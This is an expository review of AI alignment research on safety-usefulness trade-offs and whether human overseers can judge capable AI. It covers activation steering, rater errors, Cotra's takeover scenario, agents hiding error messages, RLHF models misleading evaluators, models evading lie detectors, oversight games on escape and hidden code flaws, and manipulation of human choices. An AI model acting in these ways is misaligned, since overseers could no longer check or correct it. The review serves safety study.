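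The theorem requires a model to have a badly behaved component that a prompt can strengthen, although Wolf and colleagues summarise the result as applying to any behaviour that a model has some probability of showing. A model that inserted a harmful sentence at random in one of every billion answers, whatever the prompt, would have no such component, so no prompt could make the behaviour more likely. Whether real models divide into such components is an open question, though people do get past safety training by asking models to play characters.

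The theorem gives a reason to doubt that lowering the average rate of harm will satisfy Christiano's standard for catastrophes, but it doesn't measure usefulness. A loss of usefulness would come from the defence developers chose. For example, limiting each prompt to one sentence might block these attacks but would make a chatbot almost worthless.

### Steering a model from inside

Another defence is to change the model's internal signals while it answers. Developers compare the signals that accompany good and bad responses, find a direction that separates them, and add a vector (a list of numbers) in that direction. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) calculated the effects of increasing the vector's strength, r.

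Their first theorem assumes that a straight boundary separates good from bad answers in the model's final layer, and that the added vectors push across it. If B₀ is the average behaviour score without steering, then

average behaviour score ≥ tanh(Δλ × r + arctanh(B₀))

Here Δ measures how clearly the vectors separate the answers, and λ converts the steering strength into a change in the final layer. Both symbols had different meanings earlier. The tanh function is almost linear near zero and levels off at 1, so strong enough steering makes good behaviour nearly certain, even against an adversarial prompt.

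The second theorem concerns questions unrelated to the behaviour. It assumes that steering acts on the likeliest answers to these as random noise, which is as likely to help a wrong answer as the right one. If P₀ is the original probability of a correct answer, then

new probability ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) × a × (1 + c²r²/2))

where a, which is at most 1, measures how closely the bound fits before steering, and c combines the strength of the noise with other properties of the model and question. The bound holds with probability 1 − 2/T, where T is the number of likely next words considered, so with ten of them it holds 80 per cent of the time.

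Consider a model that refuses a quarter of harmful requests and answers 80 per cent of ordinary questions correctly. If Δλ = 1, c = 0.5 and a = 1, the theorems give:

| Steering strength r | Harmful requests refused, at least | Correct answers, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 80% |
| 1 | 71% | 78% |
| 2 | 95% | 73% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 57% |
| 8 | Over 99.9% | 31% |

Safety rises roughly in proportion to r at first, while the loss of correct answers grows with r², so the tradeoff is worthwhile when r is small but not when it is large.

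The right-hand column is only a ceiling, however, so the theorem can't guarantee that a small dose does little damage. It may not prove that a small dose does any damage either. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments a was at most 0.5, and with a = 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, the ceiling stays above the original 80 per cent until r reaches about 2.8.

The case for small doses therefore depends on the experiments. The researchers steered two versions of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters and tested them on multiple-choice questions and programming. Performance was best near zero steering and fell slowly at first, then faster, as steering increased. At a strength of 2.5, the average behaviour score had turned from negative to positive, and performance on the questions had not fallen very far. The behaviours tested were refusing harmful requests and disagreeing with racist statements,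 which are simpler than recognising a harmful plan spread over many actions.

Wolf and colleagues don't claim that every kind of safety training has this cost. Steering takes one large step in a single direction, which disturbs unrelated abilities. Ordinary training need not cause the same disturbance, because it takes many small steps and can correct several behaviours at once.

### Which losses no method can avoid

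Tsipras and colleagues prove a trade-off that no training method can remove, but only for tasks in which an attacker can fake the better evidence and the remaining evidence is sometimes wrong. Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that standard image tests aren't such tasks, and that the losses there therefore come from training methods and limited data. The quantilizer's trade-off is also unavoidable as long as designers know nothing about which actions are harmful. Monteiro Paes and colleagues' limit also holds for every method, but a policy can move far from its starting point without becoming less useful.

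The failure that Cohen and colleagues describe is specific to one method, a KL limit around an imitator that never fully rules out unfamiliar behaviour. Their cautious imitator avoids this failure in theory, but it has to ask questions and may not reach the highest performance. The loss of usefulness from steering is also specific to one method. The theorem about prompts shows that making bad behaviour rare may not be enough, but it does not prove that usefulness must fall.

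None of these results shows that a strong learner must become much less useful to be safe. Two do prove some loss, which comes from not knowing whether an input is genuine or which actions cause harm. Overseers who could supply that information would reduce the loss, and with complete information the only loss would be the value of the harmful actions themselves.

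## Can people judge a learner more capable than they are?

As a learner improves, overseers find it harder to tell which of its actions cause harm. Christiano's model of catastrophes therefore requires a judge more competent than the learner. For a strong learner, that means people working with AI.

Even a judge more competent than the learner must know enough about what the learner did, and why, to evaluate it. Christiano calls this the informed oversight problem. For example, an editor who writes better than an AI may not notice that it copied a chapter from a book the editor has never read.

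Christiano proposed building the judge in stages. At first a person is more capable than the AI and can train it alone. Once the AI is about as capable as the person, it becomes the person's assistant, and the two judge the next version together. At every stage, the person and the current AI together must be more capable than the next AI. If this fails at even one stage, the AI they train may pick up faults they can't see, and that AI then helps judge the next one.

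### Which mistakes training exploits

Raters can make many mistakes without doing much damage if the mistakes are random. Suppose one answer is worth one point more than another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters pick the worse answer 27 per cent of the time, but a reward model trained on enough comparisons still learns that the difference is one point. More generally, if raters see everything that happened and err only in this random way, unlimited comparisons reveal the true value of every course of action, up to a constant that doesn't affect which is best (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024, *When Your AIs Deceive You*).

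More comparisons don't correct a consistent error. Suppose a cautious, correct answer is worth 3 points and a confident, wrong one is worth 1, but raters always add 3 points for confidence. They then pick the wrong answer 73 per cent of the time, and more comparisons only make the reward model more likely to score it higher. Reinforcement learning will then make the policy sound confident on every question, including those it can't answer. With further training against such a reward model, true quality can fall while the score rises, as happened in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

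Raters probably make more of these errors on difficult tasks, because they have to rely on signs of quality such as fluency, length and apparent expertise. A stronger learner also gets more of the difficult tasks.

### Cotra's argument

In 2022, AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra argued that training of this kind could end with AI systems taking control from people. She imagined a company that trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks, using human feedback and other measures of performance. She assumed that the company races to build the most powerful model it can, that the method works well enough for Alex to do advanced scientific research on its own, and that the company's safety work covers everyday behaviour but includes only basic precautions against a takeover.

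The argument then runs as follows:

1. Training makes Alex a creative planner with a broad understanding of the world.
2. That understanding comes to include Alex's own situation: that it is a model in training, how the training works, and how the people who rate it think.
3. Raters make consistent errors, so on some tasks Alex earns more by doing what they will approve of than by doing what they want.
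4. Alex can work out which tasks these are, and training strengthens the habit of taking advantage of them. Alex also behaves safely wherever raters are checking, because that earns reward too. Cotra calls this playing the training game.
5. After release, many copies of Alex work faster than people can follow, and human control weakens. Whatever Alex has come to want, taking control would now serve it better than pleasing raters.

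Penalties for bad behaviour don't clearly prevent this. Suppose a lie earns 0.2 more than an honest answer if raters miss it and 1 less if they catch it. If they catch crude lies half the time, a crude lie loses 0.4 on average. If they catch subtle lies 5 per cent of the time, a subtle lie gains 0.14. Training will then remove the crude lies and reinforce the subtle ones. With a penalty of 5, those subtle lies would lose 0.06 on average, but a lie that raters catch only 1 per cent of the time would still gain about 0.15. Cotra expected the same problem if people stopped an attempted takeover and penalised it, because Alex could learn to be more patient. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* that penalising plans to cheat in a model's written reasoning can lead the model to hide them.

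Cotra thought a takeover was more likely than not if all three assumptions held, but she didn't claim they would. She chose a scenario simpler and faster than the future she expected, and she wanted people to use it as a starting point for discussing precautions.

Turner's argument that a trained agent doesn't necessarily want reward applies mostly to the fifth step. The third and fourth steps don't depend on what Alex wants, because training reinforces whatever raters approve of. A model could therefore learn to tell raters what they like to hear without wanting reward, let alone wanting to seize control of it.

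Another reply is that training might make honesty a firm habit before the model understands that people are rating it. A model too weak to fool anyone gets the most reward by being honest, and once the habit is firm, it might never look for chances to deceive its raters. But raters sometimes mark down honest answers by mistake, and training then weakens the habit. Language models have also read about training and raters before they receive any feedback, so they may understand that they are being rated before the habit forms.

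Hollinsworth and colleagues give some evidence on how much an honest start helps. They trained models with simulated raters who usually preferred a lie to the truth unless a lie detector had flagged the lie. In most of their comparisons, the rate of undetected lying after reinforcement learning depended about equally on the rate before it and on how strongly the reward model favoured undetected lies. They kept each policy close to its starting point, so an honest start might matter less in longer training.

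### Convincing wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on human approval makes people worse at judging it. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct and could consult the passage. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

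The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on the general preferences of chatbot users. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for those, so they rewarded a model when its program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer as correct.

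| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often than the untrained models', although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. Carelessness doesn't explain this, since evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The trained models invented convincing statistics and made fewer obvious logical errors. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed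 58.3 per cent of that set, but the evaluator could see that it was wrong.

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later found serious problems in the code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published by ICLR Blogposts, they report that the training cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models were never given the passages. The policy usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise one, so the policy could improve its score only by sounding convincing.

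They repeated the experiment that used general chatbot preferences, this time with a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. With the newer model and the shortened passages, the reward hacking also disappeared, but accuracy hardly improved. They didn't repeat the human study or the other two experiments.

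*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* (Fluri, Chandna and Carroll, 2025), a version of the critique on LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They said that shortening text is common in training software and that they withheld the passages from the reward model on purpose to imitate people without time to check a long document.

That describes many raters fairly, but it doesn't justify hiding the passage from the policy. The experiments with questions show what happens when the learner doesn't know the answer and the reward doesn't depend on it. They provide little evidence about how often ordinary training misleads people. The result for programs is stronger. The training also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect.

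A learner much more capable than its raters might know the right answer when they couldn't check it, unlike the models in either version of the experiment. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness, and those models' answers improved and misled people far less often. Developers don't have that reward for a task that nobody can check.

### When raters see only part of what happened

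Careful, intelligent raters can also make mistakes because they can't see everything that happened. Lang and colleagues study an agent that installs software while a person reads the log. The agent can run a command that hides error messages. If it does and the installation fails, the log shows nothing, just as if the agent had never tried.

Suppose that an installation works half the time. A success is worth 10 points and doing nothing is worth 0. A failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. When the log is empty, the rater has to guess whether the agent hid a failure or did nothing. (These numbers are invented.)

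| What the agent does | True average value | Rater's estimate if 10% suspicious | Rater's estimate if 80% suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't try to install | 0 | −0.6 | −4.8 |
| Installs and shows errors | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Installs and hides errors | 2 | 4.7 | 2.6 |

A rater who thinks an empty log has a 10 per cent chance of concealing a failure values it at −0.6. An agent that hides errors therefore appears to earn 10 half the time and −0.6 the other half, an average of 4.7. Training on this rater's judgements would teach the agent to hide errors, even though showing them is better. Showing errors would score higher only if the rater put the chance of a concealed failure above 67 per cent.

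Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when an agent gets a higher score by causing people to overestimate its work. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

But suspicion also causes problems. In their second example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which produces a long report the user would rather not read. If the rater assumes an empty log means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to produce the long report every time. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan next week's.

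They prove that at least one of these problems must arise when raters give unlimited feedback and judge sensibly given what they believe, and when what they see depends entirely on what happened. If a policy looks best to raters but isn't, then compared with the policy that is best, it must make raters overestimate it more, give up real value to be underestimated less, or both. So a learner can become less useful under human feedback even when it hides nothing, because it has to prove its work to people who can't see it.

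Developers could try to correct for what raters can't see. Lang and colleagues gave the learning process an exact model of the rater's beliefs in four small simulations, and it found the best policy in three, though they attributed one success to luck. Even an exact model can fail, because some outcomes look identical to the rater. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so developers can't learn which kind of agent people prefer from any number of comparisons.

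In this example, a developer could show the rater the agent's commands. That stops working when an agent takes more steps than a person has time to read.

### Critics and debate

*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes scalable oversight as the search for ways to let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. One of the simplest is to have an AI critic list the flaws in an answer and a person check them. This helps when confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. For example, if the critic reports that a program fails on empty input, the person can test that case in seconds.

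Each answer then needs more computing, and the evaluator has to check false criticisms as well as true ones. Even an intelligent critic would miss the hidden error if it saw only the installation log, so it also needs access to the system. Wen and colleagues reviewed such aids in 2024 and found that researchers had tested few of them on errors subtle enough to mislead people.

Debate adds a second AI with a reason to find fault. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a version in which two AIs take turns making short statements about a question or proposed action, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. One can win only if the other loses. If an agent falsely claims that its installation succeeded, its opponent can win by pointing to the hidden error. The judge then has to settle only that point rather than inspect the whole system.

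In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had AI models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from fooling or escaping it. As a rough measure of the models' general ability, they used Elo scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between chatbots' answers. A 400-point lead means users would prefer the stronger model's answer about 10 times out of 11.

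They then calculated the chance of successfully overseeing a system 400 points above the first overseer, using a chain like the one Christiano proposed, in which each system oversees a slightly stronger one. They chose the number of stages that gave the best chance.

| Game | Overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
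| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The chances fall further as the gap widens. Debate does best by far, but a judge choosing between two debaters at random would be right half the time. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite US safety standards that limit aircraft to fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours of flight.

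A chain of oversight has limited benefit because every stage has to succeed. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage when it is as capable as its opponent, and loses one point of that advantage for every point by which the opponent leads in general ability. It has a 50 per cent chance of directly overseeing a system 400 points ahead. With two stages of 200 points, each succeeds 76 per cent of the time, and both succeed 58 per cent of the time. With four stages of 100 points, each succeeds 85 per cent of the time, but the chance that all four succeed falls to 52 per cent.

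Developers can improve their chances by choosing forms of oversight that favour the overseer. In most of the debate tests, stronger debaters were no better at fooling the judge, while stronger judges were right more often. When the task was to write hidden flaws, greater ability helped models more as attackers than as overseers. Stronger attackers were more likely to produce a flaw that worked, but they didn't hide the flaws better.

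All the overseers were AI models, so the results don't show how well people would do, with or without help. The debates also relied on the two sides really opposing each other, but Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. Debate requires work from two AIs and takes the judge's time, and a judge who can't decide may reject a useful proposal.

### Lie detectors

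Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it is lying. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) proposed doing this with a lie detector, a simple program that uses the model's internal signals to estimate how likely an answer is to be deceptive. Developers train the detector on examples that people have labelled. Answers that it flags go to expensive, reliable reviewers, and the rest go to cheap raters who may believe a plausible lie.

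*Avoiding AI deception* points out that the detector doesn't remove the reason to lie, because a lie that gets past it can still earn more reward than the truth. Cundy and Gleave found that some models learned to evade the detector and lied in more than 85 per cent of their answers. Others became honest, which was more likely when the detector caught more lies, when a KL penalty kept the model closer to an honest starting policy, and when the model explored less during training.

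Hollinsworth and colleagues, mostly at the AI safety group FAR.AI, tested the method on larger models in June 2026. They used DolusChat, a collection of 65,000 examples in which a model has sensitive information and can either reveal it or mislead the user. In one example, an activist asks an AI assistant how her plans are going, and the assistant knows that her personal data has leaked to the company she is protesting against.

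The researchers simulated both kinds of reviewer. The cheap reviewers preferred an unflagged lie to the truth 73 per cent of the time, while the reliable ones chose a flagged lie only 12 per cent of the time. The researchers used the detector only for these comparisons, not to score the model during reinforcement learning, so the model had less chance to learn to disguise its internal signals.

With a detector set to catch 99 per cent of lies, undetected lies fell from 34 per cent of answers for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14 per cent for one with 405 billion. This is encouraging, because one might expect a larger model to exploit the cheap raters more effectively. Larger reward models learned the raters' preference for undetected lies better when the detector was weaker, but larger policies were more honest before reinforcement learning began. The trend was reliable only for detectors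 that caught at least 80 per cent of lies, and the researchers ran few experiments at the largest size. A rate of 14 per cent is also far from meeting Christiano's standard for catastrophes.

The main drawback is false alarms, which rise sharply when the detector's training examples differ from the answers it has to check. Hollinsworth and colleagues measured this with detectors that caught 90 per cent of lies. The last two columns below apply their rates to a hypothetical batch of 100,000 answers that includes 1,000 lies, and assume that each flagged answer takes five minutes of expert time.

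| Model | Detector's training examples | Honest answers flagged | Answers to review | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Same kind as the task | 0.3% | 1,197 | 100 |
| Llama | Simple true and false facts | 14% | 14,760 | 1,230 |
| Qwen | Questions that put pressure on a model to lie | 43% | 43,470 | 3,620 |

A simplified version of the method rejects every flagged answer without asking an expert. When the detector caught at least 90 per cent of lies, this version left about as few undetected lies as the full method. But it treats false alarms as lies, so a badly matched detector would penalise a large share of honest answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend it only when false alarms are rare.

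Other tests give less reason to trust such detectors. In Wen and colleagues' study, a similar detector was almost perfect at recognising faulty code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than chance on programs from the model trained with the two simple tests. Perhaps that model didn't represent its programs as wrong, so there was no internal sign of lying to detect.

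DolusChat is also easier than many real cases. The conversation always contains the information that exposes the lie, so an AI could find the lie just by reading the text. The study didn't include models that reason at length before answering, and it didn't measure whether the training reduced the models' other abilities.

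## Would the same training constrain a human, and can human overseers be relied on?

People are already subject to something like the training proposed for a strong learner. Laws and audits penalise bad conduct, bonuses reward good work, and investigators sometimes stage temptations to see who gives in. How well these measures work on people gives some idea of how well the training would work on a learner. People also judge the learner's behaviour, and if it could exploit weaknesses in their judgement, they would reward it for doing so.

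### What rewards and penalties do to people

When a law forbids something profitable, people look for the closest permitted substitute, much as Yudkowsky's AI did when its programmers banned heroin. Incentives can also do harm when nobody breaks a rule. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) asks why employers often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output and workers respond strongly to bonuses.

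Supporters of teacher bonuses for good test results expect teachers to work harder. Opponents expect teachers to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, because the tests measure only basic skills. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating, which AI researchers would call reward hacking.

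In the model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and the employer can reward only the tasks they can measure. Suppose that scores measure the tested work exactly, and that time spent on it leaves less for everything else. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula then reduces to

best bonus per hour = value of an hour of tested work − value of the other work it displaces

If scores are noisy and teachers dislike risk, the best bonus is smaller still.

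Suppose an hour of tested work is worth £10 and an hour of other teaching £15. For each extra pound of hourly bonus, a teacher adds one hour of tested work a week and drops 0.4 hours of other teaching. The last column shows the value of the added tested work minus both the value of the lost teaching and the cost to the teacher of the extra effort.

| Bonus per hour of tested work | Tested work added | Other work lost | Net gain per week |
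|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 0 hours | 0 hours | £0 |
| £2 | 2 hours | 0.8 hours | £6 |
| £4 | 4 hours | 1.6 hours | £8 |
| £8 | 8 hours | 3.2 hours | £0 |
| £10 | 10 hours | 4 hours | −£10 |

The best bonus is £4, although the work it pays for is worth £10 an hour. If each hour of tested work displaced 0.8 hours of other teaching, the formula would give a bonus of −£2. A negative bonus would pay teachers for bad scores, which they can produce without any effort, so the best choice would be no bonus.

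Gao and colleagues measured the same trade-off in language models. Tested work increases all the way down the table, while the net gain rises and then falls. A large bonus has the same effect as a weak KL penalty. Reducing the bonus protects untested work but results in somewhat less tested work.

A fixed wage is like leaving a learner at its starting policy. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers would teach some higher-order skills without being paid extra for them, and a fixed wage would be useless if they didn't. A language model that has learned to imitate good examples also does useful work before it gets any reward. Designers can't fall back on a weak reward for a learner that starts with random behaviour, because it does no useful work at the start.

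Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove an extreme version of the result. In it, a builder can divide attention freely between finishing on time, which the customer can measure, and taking care over details, which the customer can't. If the job is worthless without that care, a fixed price is best, because any bonus for punctuality would draw all the builder's attention to finishing on time. They suggest this is why contracts for home remodelling rarely reward punctuality, while contracts for commercial buildings, whose quality is easier to specify and check, often do.

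Employers can also restrict what employees do at work, which Holmstrom and Milgrom describe as a substitute for rewarding good performance. Or they can give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. AI developers could similarly train one model hard on problems that software can check and another lightly on work that needs judgement, although they would then have to build and coordinate two systems.

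Another option is to let workers own whatever is hard to measure. A fast-food franchisee keeps at least 90 per cent of sales but also owns the restaurant's future value, and so has a reason not to run the restaurant down. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus on sales or profit. It is hard to see an equivalent of ownership for an AI, because developers can offer it only more reward, and they would again have to measure what they reward.

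Sting operations are a human counterpart to adversarial training. Suppose a clerk gains £1,000 from a real bribe and loses £20,000 by accepting one from an investigator. If the clerk can't tell the two apart, accepting loses money on average once more than about 5 per cent of offers are staged. The clerk will then refuse every bribe without becoming more honest. A clerk who learned to recognise investigators would go back to taking bribes from everyone else, just as a deceptive model would misbehave once it could recognise tests.

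### People bred for obedience

Training changes the learner's policy itself, whereas penalties change what people find worthwhile. Christiano has suggested that selective breeding is a better comparison for training than natural selection, because breeders, like AI developers, choose what to select for. He thought humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely be so across the range of behaviour that people show today. He also found it plausible that, if the smartest of the people who were still friendly kept running the process carefully, it would fail only far beyond present human abilities.

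A staff member at MIRI replied that selection shapes only what the selector can detect. Tigers are bright orange, which people can easily see, because their prey have trouble distinguishing orange from green. Dog breeders got the pugs and bulldogs they wanted, but with unwanted breathing problems. Breeders at least start with a familiar animal that varies in fairly predictable ways, whereas the staff member expected AI systems to vary in many more ways, most of which nobody checks.

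One critic of this reply pointed out that developers also have an advantage over breeders, because they can show a network billions of examples of what it should do. Networks tend to learn simple rules that fit their examples, so the existence of countless strange rules that would also fit is not a good reason to expect training to produce one. The critic still considered AI extremely dangerous, but thought the hard part was knowing which examples to choose.

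Christiano's thought experiment makes a stronger case that training can shape typical behaviour than that it can meet his own standard for catastrophes. If breeding left one person in a million willing to do something terrible, a population of eight billion would include 8,000 such people. The breeders would also have to distinguish friendly people from those who were good at appearing friendly, and raters face the same problem with a capable model.

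A strong learner may be harder to constrain than a human in some ways and easier in others. People feel sympathy and shame that don't come from laws. They can't copy themselves, and they are rarely much more capable than everyone who might stop them. Some of the good behaviour that laws seem to produce probably depends on these facts, and a strong learner might share none of them. But developers can erase a model's memory, repeat the same temptation ten thousand times and adjust its weights after each failure, while a government can't do anything comparable to a citizen.

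Human obedience is therefore weak evidence that training will constrain a learner. The comparison with humans holds better for the problem of unmeasured work. A model doesn't get tired as a teacher does, but it often can't give an answer that both scores well and is good.

### Can human judgement have adversarial examples?

Human overseers make mistakes even when nobody is trying to mislead them. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and decision theory, argued in 2018 that overseers may also have weaknesses like those of image classifiers and other machine learning systems, which often fail on adversarial examples and in situations unlike their training. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different, since people also formed them in a narrow range of circumstances.

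An AI could exploit such weaknesses without meaning any harm. It might offer people new options that parts of their minds can't resist, such as far more addictive games, or give them power faster than their moral thinking could adapt. An AI that sincerely tried to learn what people most want could end up searching for whatever gets the strongest reaction from them, which is how an attacker looks for adversarial examples. It could also produce moral arguments that were wrong but extremely convincing.

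Wei Dai worried about deliberate manipulation for another reason. An AI can easily learn to manipulate someone because success is easy to measure by whether the person accepts the idea. Teaching an AI to defend people against manipulation is harder because nobody knows how to distinguish it from useful information. People could refuse all outside contact, but they would then lose the discussions that help them correct their views.

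One commenter asked how values could have adversarial examples at all. A classifier that labels a cat as a truck is wrong, but if we judge outcomes by a person's values, there seems to be nothing for those values to be wrong about. The commenter also expected to feel indifferent between two completely alien situations, whereas Wei Dai expected something close to random preferences.

Wei Dai had no full answer, but replied that some values seem less arbitrary than others. A value that someone has held since childhood, or can defend philosophically, has a better claim than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain. A random reaction to an alien situation is more like the value caused by the cosmic ray. Wei Dai also suggested that people value things as they picture them, so an attacker could exploit the picture without changing their values.

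The objection somewhat weakens Wei Dai's broadest claim, but it gives little reason to rely on overseers. They mostly judge factual questions, such as whether a program works or a plan is safe. If a person approves a plan after an hour of skilled persuasion but would have rejected it after a week with all the evidence, the approval was a mistake by that person's own standards.

Another researcher thought the comparison with classifiers was weaker than it looked, because people can reason explicitly and notice when they don't understand a situation. This ability has worked in environments very unlike the one humans evolved in. Wei Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but said that both can err in the same direction, or one can be confident enough to override the other. Cults and conspiracy theories show that even human manipulators sometimes fool both, and an AI could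 search much harder for ways to do this.

### Altered images and rigged games

The closest human parallel to a classifier's adversarial examples comes from studies of vision. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports tests in which people had little time to classify images that researchers had altered to fool neural networks. In one test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, and they leaned towards the one the researchers were targeting. This suggests that the alterations affected people as well as machines.

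The bias was significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly. This may be because successful alterations made people more confident, and so faster, rather than because taking longer protects them. The groups of images that biased people most also got the fastest answers.

Google DeepMind (2024) later reported experiments in which subtle alterations designed for machines influenced human judgement. In a talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, one of the researchers showed that the bias grew with the size of the alteration. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that small alterations designed with ordinary networks left people's judgements stable, but those designed with networks hardened against attack could change what people saw. Making a network robust may therefore make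 it more useful for designing alterations that fool people, perhaps because it comes to rely on features more like those people use.

These experiments tested people who only glanced at pictures, but an overseer can usually look again. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, studied choices that people make over many rounds. They trained a neural network to predict people's choices in a simple game, then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to steer the network's predicted choices. Finally, they had the adversary play against new people.

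In the first game, a person repeatedly chose between two squares and sometimes got a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward. It tried to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the whole game. Someone who always chose the left square would therefore get as many rewards as someone who always chose the right.

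The 157 people who played the game chose the target square 70 per cent of the time. The adversary rewarded the target early on, until people had settled on it. Then it used up the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to choose that square and would probably miss them. The adversary gave people no false information and controlled only the timing of the rewards, which were all real.

In the second game, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and do nothing when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only when the rare symbols appeared and got no information about how the person was doing. People made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

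In the third experiment, a person received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of it with the adversary. The researchers tripled the investment, and the adversary chose how much to pay back. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, cut repayments once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than an adversary that repaid at random. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary to equalise the two sides' earnings, and it narrowed the gap, so the same method can steer people towards fairness.

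A 20-point bias towards one of two equally good squares harmed nobody, but the method is more worrying than the results. Training a chatbot on human feedback follows nearly the same steps, with a different goal. Dezfouli's adversary was rewarded for steering people's choices, while a chatbot is rewarded for winning their approval, which it can also do by steering them.

### How persuasive AI has become

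Overseers often have to judge explanations and arguments, so persuasion matters more to them than rewards for clicking on squares. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The median conversation in the main experiment lasted 14 minutes.

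The table shows how far human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a neutral chat, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Shift by people, in points | AI's additional shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
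| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

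AI also changed what people did. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasive effect very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up.

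Overseers should have some advantages over the participants. They want to find the right answer, can check sources and know that the learner may be trying to win their approval. The participants gave opinions on policy, where changing your mind isn't necessarily a mistake, and the AI had instructions to persuade them. But overseers who can't check every claim would face the same difficulty as the participants, who mostly couldn't tell true claims from false ones.

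### Showing overseers less

If information makes AI persuasive, developers could limit how much a learner tells its overseer and how fast. Hackenburg and colleagues tested a restricted AI that wrote about 55 words every 92 seconds, close to the human debaters' pace. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Even so, it moved opinion by nearly 10 points, about 70 per cent of the unrestricted AI's effect.

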